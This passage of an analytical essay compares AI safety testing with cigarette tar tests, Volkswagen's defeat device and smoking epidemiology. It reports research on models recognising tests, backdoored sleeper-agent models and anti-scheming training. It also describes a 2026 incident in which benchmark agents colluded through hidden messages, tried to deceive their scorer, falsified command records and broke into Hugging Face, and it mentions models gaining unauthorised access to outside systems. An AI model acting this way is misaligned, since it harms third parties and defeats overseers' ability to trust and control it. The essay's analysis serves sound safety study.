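The European Union limits cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, measured by a similar machine test from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other bodies asked the national product safety regulator to enforce the limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 brands with the filter holes taped and found 2 to 26 times as much tar as the manufacturers had reported. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports a later round using the World Health Organization's Intense method, which blocks the holes and takes larger, more frequent puffs. Every brand in that round exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide.

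| Brand | Tar by the ISO method (mg) | Tar by the WHO Intense method (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 | 22 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 |
| Texas Red House Red | 10 | 19 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 |

By the official ISO method, Marlboro Red has ten times as much tar as Marlboro Prime, but by the WHO method it has only about 1.6 times as much. The two methods rank Karelia S crème and Texas Red House Red in opposite order, so the ISO figures can mislead a smoker who only wants to know which of two brands is worse. The WHO method also uses a machine and does not reproduce how any particular person smokes. It blocks every ventilation hole in the filter, whereas industry researchers assumed that smokers' lips cover at most about half of them.

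The regulator refused the foundation's request, and a Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as case C-160/20. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the judges held that the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers, but did not bind the general public, because the EU had never published the standards in its Official Journal. They would not use the studies criticising the method to assess the law, because the studies were more recent than the law. The Rotterdam court then decided that the method was inconsistent with the EU directive and, as DutchNews' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reported, gave the regulator six weeks to start enforcing the limits properly.

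That victory did not last. The case returned to Luxembourg on appeal, and in April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation could not insist on another method because it had been able to read the standards, according to the court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). The case now goes back to a Dutch tribunal. According to *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), on the campaigners' own site, TabakNee, the Dutch regulator and health ministry agree in principle that the test is inadequate. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) notes that the European Commission has the power to adapt the test. Until it does, a cigarette that passes is legal whatever its smokers inhale. Lawmakers who write a particular AI benchmark into a statute would run the same risk.

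### Volkswagen's defeat device

A ventilated cigarette is the same object in the machine and in the hand, and only the smoking differs. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that changed their own operation:

1. For approval, a laboratory runs a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and measures the exhaust.
2. Volkswagen's software monitored signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.
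3. When these signals matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full.
4. At other times it switched to settings that made the controls less effective. The cars then emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The study that led to Volkswagen's exposure was small. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how European diesel engines sold in America performed on the road. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall that their group at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing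 of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how they also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the standard. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory, so a fault in the two cars was unlikely to explain the excess. Regulators pressed the company for an explanation and refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without one. In September 2015 it admitted to a second set of engine settings "intended to run only during certification testing", according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean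 Air Act violations*.

European regulators were already working on road tests. ICCT (2014) collected measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Nearly all the suppliers of its European data belonged to a European Commission group that was preparing to add road tests to the approval process, and these tests have since become part of it.

Official fuel figures were wrong even without secret software, because carmakers exploited loose rules in the old European laboratory test, which was also gentler than normal driving. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2016) compared official figures with records from drivers and leasing companies. Real carbon dioxide emissions, which rise with fuel use, exceeded the official figures by about 9% for cars new in 2001 and 42% for those new in 2015. Europe began introducing a more demanding test in 2017 and later required new cars to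 record their own fuel use. The European Commission used those records to report in 2024 that petrol cars registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars about 18% more. The two sets of data are not strictly comparable, but the gap seems to have narrowed considerably.

The new test failed badly for plug-in hybrids. The Commission found that those registered in 2021 emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2025) calculated from official data that the ratio had reached almost five for cars registered in 2023. The official calculation assumed that people would drive on battery power much more than they do.

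### Three ways for a test to fail

Test results can mislead in three ways. A company can design its product for the test, as Volkswagen did. It can choose which results to report. Or the test may never have matched ordinary use, as with the smoking machine. These problems can occur together, as when cigarette makers designed their filters around a test that was already unrealistic. But each requires different evidence to prove. AI has a documented case of each, although two of the cases concern popularity rather than safety.

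In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, ranked second. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had described its entry as experimental, so it was much less secretive than Volkswagen was about its software, but readers still learned little from the ranking about the model they could get. There is no public evidence that any developer has programmed a frontier model to behave well only in safety tests.

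*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on the same site. A few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest score can overstate a model's quality even if nobody tunes the model to the test. If the 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would overstate the model's quality by about 20 points on average. A developer could likewise run several safety benchmarks and publish only the most favourable result.

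Selective reporting was harder with cigarette ratings because, from 1967, the FTC ran its own testing programme covering every brand sold in the United States. AI safety benchmarks have no equivalent. A bad test that covers every product can be more informative than a good one whose results each company may choose not to report.

AI safety tests do not always match how people use a product. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken over a long conversation. People in distress sometimes talk to a chatbot for hours, but most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed tested single exchanges. A developer could run such benchmarks honestly, publish every result and still give users a false idea of how the product will respond to them.

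### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's cars could detect an emissions test only because engineers had written software to do so, whereas an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. This ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model whose training text includes material about AI testing can detect that.

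In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from both, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the one from a test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. These models are now old, so the comparison with people may no longer hold.

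A model's ability to tell tests from real use matters if it behaves differently in the two, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it sometimes does. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and the experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes that a situation is real.

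Anthropic has published similar evidence about its own models in its system cards, the documents that report a model's tests and safeguards. In 2025 it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. In early 2026 Apollo Research looked at an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found nothing egregious, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

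Counts of how often models mention being tested are hard to interpret. They can understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or overstate it, because a model may mention a suspicion and then act as it would have anyway. Some models also suspect a test during real use, and if that suspicion makes them behave better, their users benefit.

In the Volkswagen case, investigators could infer deceit from the gap between laboratory and road emissions, because someone at the company had to have written the second set of engine settings. Evaluation awareness in an AI model does not support the same inference. A gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in use could come from deliberate design, a side effect of training or an unrealistic test, so it does not by itself prove that the developer cheated. A critic would also need evidence about the developer's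 conduct, such as that it knew its model often recognised tests and advertised the results without saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic published the figures above themselves, which is evidence against that charge in these instances but does not make their test results more reliable.

This difference is mostly bad for the public. Volkswagen's managers could have ended the deception by ordering engineers to remove the software, but an honest AI developer has no equivalent software to remove. It can make its tests more realistic, but a more capable model may still distinguish them from real use, and training a model to behave well in tests may teach it to recognise them.

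### Measuring real use

Road testing worked for cars because it measured emissions in actual driving. The closest AI equivalent is to examine what models do with real users. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had newer models write the next reply. The models showed fewer signs of suspecting a test than they did in artificial scenarios. The method also exposed a fault that nobody had designed a test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

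The West Virginia researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car and drive it. Records of how people use ChatGPT or Gemini belong to the companies and contain private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's study without its permission.

A more basic limit is that the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. The Volkswagens emitted too much nitrogen oxide on ordinary journeys, so a few thousand kilometres were enough to expose them. Suppose instead that a model has a small probability *p* of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, and that *n* independent uses have passed without one. The highest value of *p* that is still consistent with this record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

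(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After a billion safe uses, the risk of disaster could still be as high as three in a billion per use. At that rate, ten billion uses in a year could lead to 30 disasters. The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if a model behaves differently when someone gives it more power or a rare opportunity to do harm.

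Regulators could discover Volkswagen's cheating after years of sales and still order repairs and fine the company. The delay was harmful but survivable. If a catastrophe must never happen, detecting it afterwards does not protect anyone from it. Monitoring real use can still catch frequent, milder faults, such as misleading a user about a web search, and can show whether laboratory results hold up in ordinary conditions. To learn how a model would act in a situation too dangerous to allow, researchers have to simulate it, and the model may recognise the simulation as a test.

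## Showing that a product is dangerous before a catastrophe has happened

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of the evidence, reports that new cases among men in the UK rose about fifteenfold in the early twentieth century. Men had also taken up smoking in large numbers, but many other things increased in the same decades, and some people attributed the rise to car exhaust or better diagnosis. Researchers settled whether smoking was the cause by finding people with the disease and asking how much they smoked. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has not happened, so anyone who warns of one needs another kind of evidence.

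### How patients made the case against cigarettes

German researchers published two case-control studies, in 1939 and 1943, that compared the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer. Few English-speaking scientists noticed, partly because of the war. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in London, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published larger studies of the same kind.

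Doll and Hill's interviewers questioned lung cancer patients in London hospitals and matched each one with another patient of the same sex and similar age who did not have the disease. Of 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers. Of the 649 men in the comparison group, 27 were. A case-control study can't measure what share of smokers get cancer, because the researchers decide how many patients to include, but it can compare the odds of having smoked:

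(647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14.

For a rare disease, this ratio is close to how many times more likely smokers are than non-smokers to get it. The figure of 14 is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smoking patients. But the men with cancer also included more heavy smokers, and that difference was based on many more people. Wynder and Graham found that 96.5% of 605 men with lung cancer had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7% of male hospital patients without cancer.

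Both studies had weaknesses. An interviewer who knows the diagnosis may press a patient harder about cigarettes. Doll and Hill could check for this because some patients were thought to have lung cancer when they were interviewed but turned out not to have it. Those patients had smoked about as much as the comparison group, so the interviewers' expectations could not explain the result. Sick people may also misremember their habits. To avoid this problem, Doll and Hill asked 40,701 British doctors about their smoking before the disease appeared and then followed them for 50 years, as *Epidemiological science and cancer control* describes.

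Other researchers varied the comparison group. *Lung Cancer and Tobacco Smoking in Norway* compared patients with one group of lung tumours to patients with another, and still found risks of the same order as those in four earlier studies. Anyone who blamed a hidden cause now had to find one that increased with the number of cigarettes a person smoked, in several countries and with whichever comparison group researchers chose, and nobody did. Tobacco companies kept up their public denials for decades, but criticizing one study no longer weakened the others.

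This evidence had to come from groups rather than from one patient. *Mortality from Lung Cancer among Non-smokers* (Doll, 1953) reported that non-smokers get lung cancer too, so a company could dispute the cause of any single death. A difference between hundreds of smokers and hundreds of non-smokers was much harder to dispute. Researchers could find enough non-smokers even though 80% of British men smoked in 1950, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005).

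### Climate is the closer precedent

Climate scientists had to warn of harm before there were victims. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led people to look for it. Bommasani and colleagues note that the 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute treated a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic, and Exxon later made its own projections. A government that refused to act until it saw casualties would have waited for decades.

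Climate scientists also had to show a danger in advance, but they had a theory of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, could measure its concentration in the air, and could compare their projections with the temperature every few years. Bommasani and colleagues argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That's true, but physicists can calculate the energy it would release. There is no comparable theory for estimating, from a model's test results, how likely its developer is to lose control of it.

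*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) contrasts AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, so they can estimate how often an enormous one will occur. AI incidents have no known relationship between frequency and severity. If ten agents break out of their test environments this year, nobody can calculate from that how many will cause a disaster.

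A reader of their essay raised another difficulty. Climate scientists can project what will happen if nobody tries to cut emissions, but it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI, because developers try to make their models controllable anyway so that people will buy them.

### Harms that have victims

Some people harmed by AI are easy to identify. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, listed scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations as harms with clear evidence. Fraudsters had used cloned voices, for example. They described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. The evidence for hacking has since become clearer, and in 2026 AI agents attacked at least one well-known company.

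Deaths are harder to attribute. Several families have sued chatbot developers over suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. People who never use chatbots also die by suicide, just as non-smokers get lung cancer, so one death can't show how much chatbots change the risk. A case-control study might, but researchers would need records of use that the companies hold. Unlike a cigarette, however, a chatbot leaves a transcript, so a court can read what the product told the user and may find the developer responsible without any statistics.

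Even conclusive proof that a chatbot harmed a user would be weak evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. A chatbot may fail a distressed teenager because it agrees too readily with whatever he writes, and this fault has no known connection to the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Likewise, a developer that stopped fraud and bad advice would not have shown that its model was useless to terrorists. A developer that ignored warnings about suicidal users might ignore other warnings too, but its conduct doesn't show what the model can do.

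Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers without permission needs some of the abilities it would need to escape its own developer's control.

### What a clean record can prove

A developer whose product has had no victims can cite that record as evidence of safety, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. After *n* trials without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk per trial is still about 3/*n*. This result, known as the rule of three, applies to test runs as well as real use.

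After a million runs without a failure, the risk could therefore still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses of the model would produce 3,000 failures. To lower the upper limit to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion runs without a failure.

The limit is much looser for short records. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and that these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. With so few trials the approximation is poor, but the exact limit is

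1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28.

The first nine shuttle flights succeeded, which was consistent with losing more than one flight in four. It was also consistent with NASA's eventual loss rate of about 1.5%, or two shuttles in 135 missions.

Even these limits hold only for independent trials that resemble future use. An OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 met neither condition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

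In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages in a system meant for installing software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it.

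The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they got the answer, so they tried to deceive it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers they had.

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many had written that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused. Platformer reports that investigators found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running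 another. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, after the agents had also got into OpenAI's own research systems, and the company connected the two events the next day. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face reported losing control of five customer datasets, an internal database, credentials and a small set of code repositories. The incident harmed Hugging Face, but it was also a near miss, meaning that it caused little harm and showed how serious harm could occur.

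The 1,200 agents were not independent trials, because once one of them found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds followed. The trouble also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. A developer that had removed those 198 tasks beforehand might have collected thousands of runs without incident and felt reassured.

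### How much a near miss proves

People who have studied the incident disagree about how alarming it is. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a human. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, emphasizes the failure of oversight and warns of inflated claims about such events.

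OpenAI's account supports both readings. The company had switched off or never applied many of the safeguards that its customers' models run with. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. So ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack, and one of the best-funded AI companies had not taken them. The reduction also matters less if customers run agents a hundred times as often as researchers do.

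Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what matters most for a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires agents to escape control, then to go unnoticed for long enough, and then to do something lethal on a large scale. Someone who gave each step a 1% chance, once the previous one had happened, would put the overall chance at one in a million. If the incident persuaded them that the first two steps were as likely as not, their estimate would rise to

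0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. That is an enormous change, but the answer still depends on a third number that the incident did little to measure. Agents that will break into a company to pass a test may or may not be willing to kill people.

The investigation had other limits. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from omissions they flagged. They also admit to weighing the risk that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

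Doll and Hill's critics could recruit their own patients, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work, because the company has shut down the model mainly responsible.

Separate incidents can provide some evidence of danger before a catastrophe. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank IST, placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. In one, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude manipulated people during a security test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. Similar behaviour in models from two developers is harder to explain away as one company's carelessness. Three incidents are still a very small sample, limited to those that somebody noticed and disclosed.

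### Evidence from tests and deliberately flawed models

Developers can test whether a model can do something dangerous before anyone tries it. Bommasani and colleagues reported that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The successors to these models are much more capable.

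A result like this is like finding a carcinogen in cigarette smoke, in that it identifies a means of harm without showing how many people will suffer. Knowing the answers to virology questions is also different from being able to do the laboratory work. Poor performance by the model is even harder to interpret, because a better prompt or tools might bring out an ability that the testers missed.

Researchers can also build a fault into a model to test whether safety methods catch it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that if a model acquired such a fault, its developer might not be able to train it out. Because the researchers put this fault there themselves, the experiment leaves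 open whether models acquire such faults in normal training.

The Hugging Face incident is more informative on that point. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, nobody had built the main model to misbehave. OpenAI's review found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to it. The incident therefore complements the deliberately flawed models, although the faults are different.

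### Whether to act on such evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". As Bommasani and colleagues quote it, early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities suddenly jump.

Casper and colleagues think the dilemma is much less severe for process regulation, which limits how developers go about their work, than for substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with AI. A requirement to print nutrition facts on food is process regulation, while a ban on an ingredient is substantive. Ignorance about AI risks can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requirements to register models, assess their risks and let outsiders examine them produce the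 missing evidence. Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that these rules are a burden by arguing that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. They respond to the objection that disclosure will lead to stricter laws by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

Casper and colleagues also accuse some opponents of regulation of sounding like the tobacco industry's defenders. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a California AI bill for its emphasis on hypothetical risks. The wording is similar, but by 1965 researchers had already produced the evidence the doctor was asking for, several times over. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI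 would cause mass casualties, so it was not dishonest to say that it was missing. Climate change is a fairer comparison for their argument, because there too, anyone who demanded to see damage first would see it only once it was too late to prevent.

Other critics think that gathering evidence is too weak a response. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for warning of civilisational catastrophe and then proposing to start with transparency laws. The July incident partly supports this criticism, because OpenAI had the evidence and failed to act on it. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Process rules could deal with such a failure only if they also settled who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test.

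Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of the probability of human extinction as evidence. They argue that such an estimate has to come from past cases, a theory or somebody's judgment, and that extinction from AI has no past cases and no adequate theory. Judgments vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

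A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

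Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that even guessed numbers are useful because they show what would change people's minds. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. The mistake supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called extinction "very unlikely", but being able to catch it does not make either number a sound basis for a law.

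Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions are likely to increase the danger. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify doing so. That principle is reasonable for a government, but it has less bearing on a company deciding what to do with its own models.

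After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller tests. OpenAI accepted the cost and delay although nobody had died and nobody had established the probability of a catastrophe.

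## Companies that deny a danger and companies that announce it

Cigarette companies spent decades denying that smoking killed people. The heads of several leading AI companies volunteer that their products might kill everyone. The contrast suggests an argument in the companies' defence:

1. Industries that deceive the public about safety deny that their products are dangerous.
2. The leaders of AI companies announce that their products are dangerous.
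3. So AI companies' safety claims are not like the tobacco industry's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast by CBS in November 2025 that if AI companies kept quiet about the risks, they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

### When cigarette companies stopped denying

The first premise fits the tobacco industry until the late 1990s. In the 1980s the companies routinely denied that nicotine was addictive. The Tobacco Institute, their trade association, explained the legal reason in an internal memo. The companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of Philip Morris's documents, dates that company's change of position to 1997. After heavy losses in court, Philip Morris told a US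 Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", but insisted that a proper definition had to include intoxication and physical withdrawal. It also promised to stop debating the subject outside litigation.

Its leaders soon saw advantages in the admission. In 1999 Philip Morris began a publicity programme, known internally as PM21, that advertised its gifts to the arts and to charities working on homelessness and domestic abuse. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes a confidential document in which the company described the aim as "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris". The company also paid for programmes to help people quit smoking, which McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, attribute to its worries about regulation. According to *New century*,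 international tobacco companies also acknowledged the research on smoking and health as part of their responsibility programmes, and in 2004 British American Tobacco won a prize at an accounting firm's "Building Public Trust Awards", although cigarettes were still as deadly as before.

A company can greenwash without denying the danger. HSBC took climate change for granted in its posters about planting trees, since a bank has no reason to boast about storing carbon unless carbon is a problem. The posters misled people about how much the bank was helping.

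The remaining difference is timing. Philip Morris conceded the danger after it had lost in court, whereas AI leaders started warning when no court or regulator was making them. Few industries have done that. Kayser-Bril points out that even nuclear energy companies always played down either the chance of a catastrophe or its size. Airlines avoided the whole subject. The historian Richard Popp, cited in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), found that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements in case they made people think of a crash.

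### What AI companies have announced

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, because models were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also persuaded him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of them might be able to take over the entire internet, causing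 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei did not propose to stop training models. Anthropic would immediately admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, but the limits on speed would need agreement among companies and then among governments. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their faults.

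On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus that a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put their length at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, that its ability to measure their alignment might therefore decline, and that the whole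 insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that these warnings deserve more weight than earlier ones because Anthropic made them under legal liability. This is only partly right, because liability also leads lawyers to list nearly every risk, however remote. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but they have little to complain about if it lists an unlikely one. The length of Anthropic's list of risks is therefore poor evidence of how worried its managers are. Specific admissions are better evidence, especially those that could put off a buyer, such as Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests.

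Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the prospectus too mild, complaining that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and played down its willingness to pay for safety. A warning that AI "could" be catastrophic is also much weaker than estimates from within the company. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A lead researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization*.

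Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In his essay the month before, Amodei wrote that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". A company can hold both views if it thinks its rivals will go ahead anyway, but the prospectus was written for investors and the essay for the public, and anyone who read only one of them would get a different idea of Anthropic's priorities.

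### AI companies that do not warn

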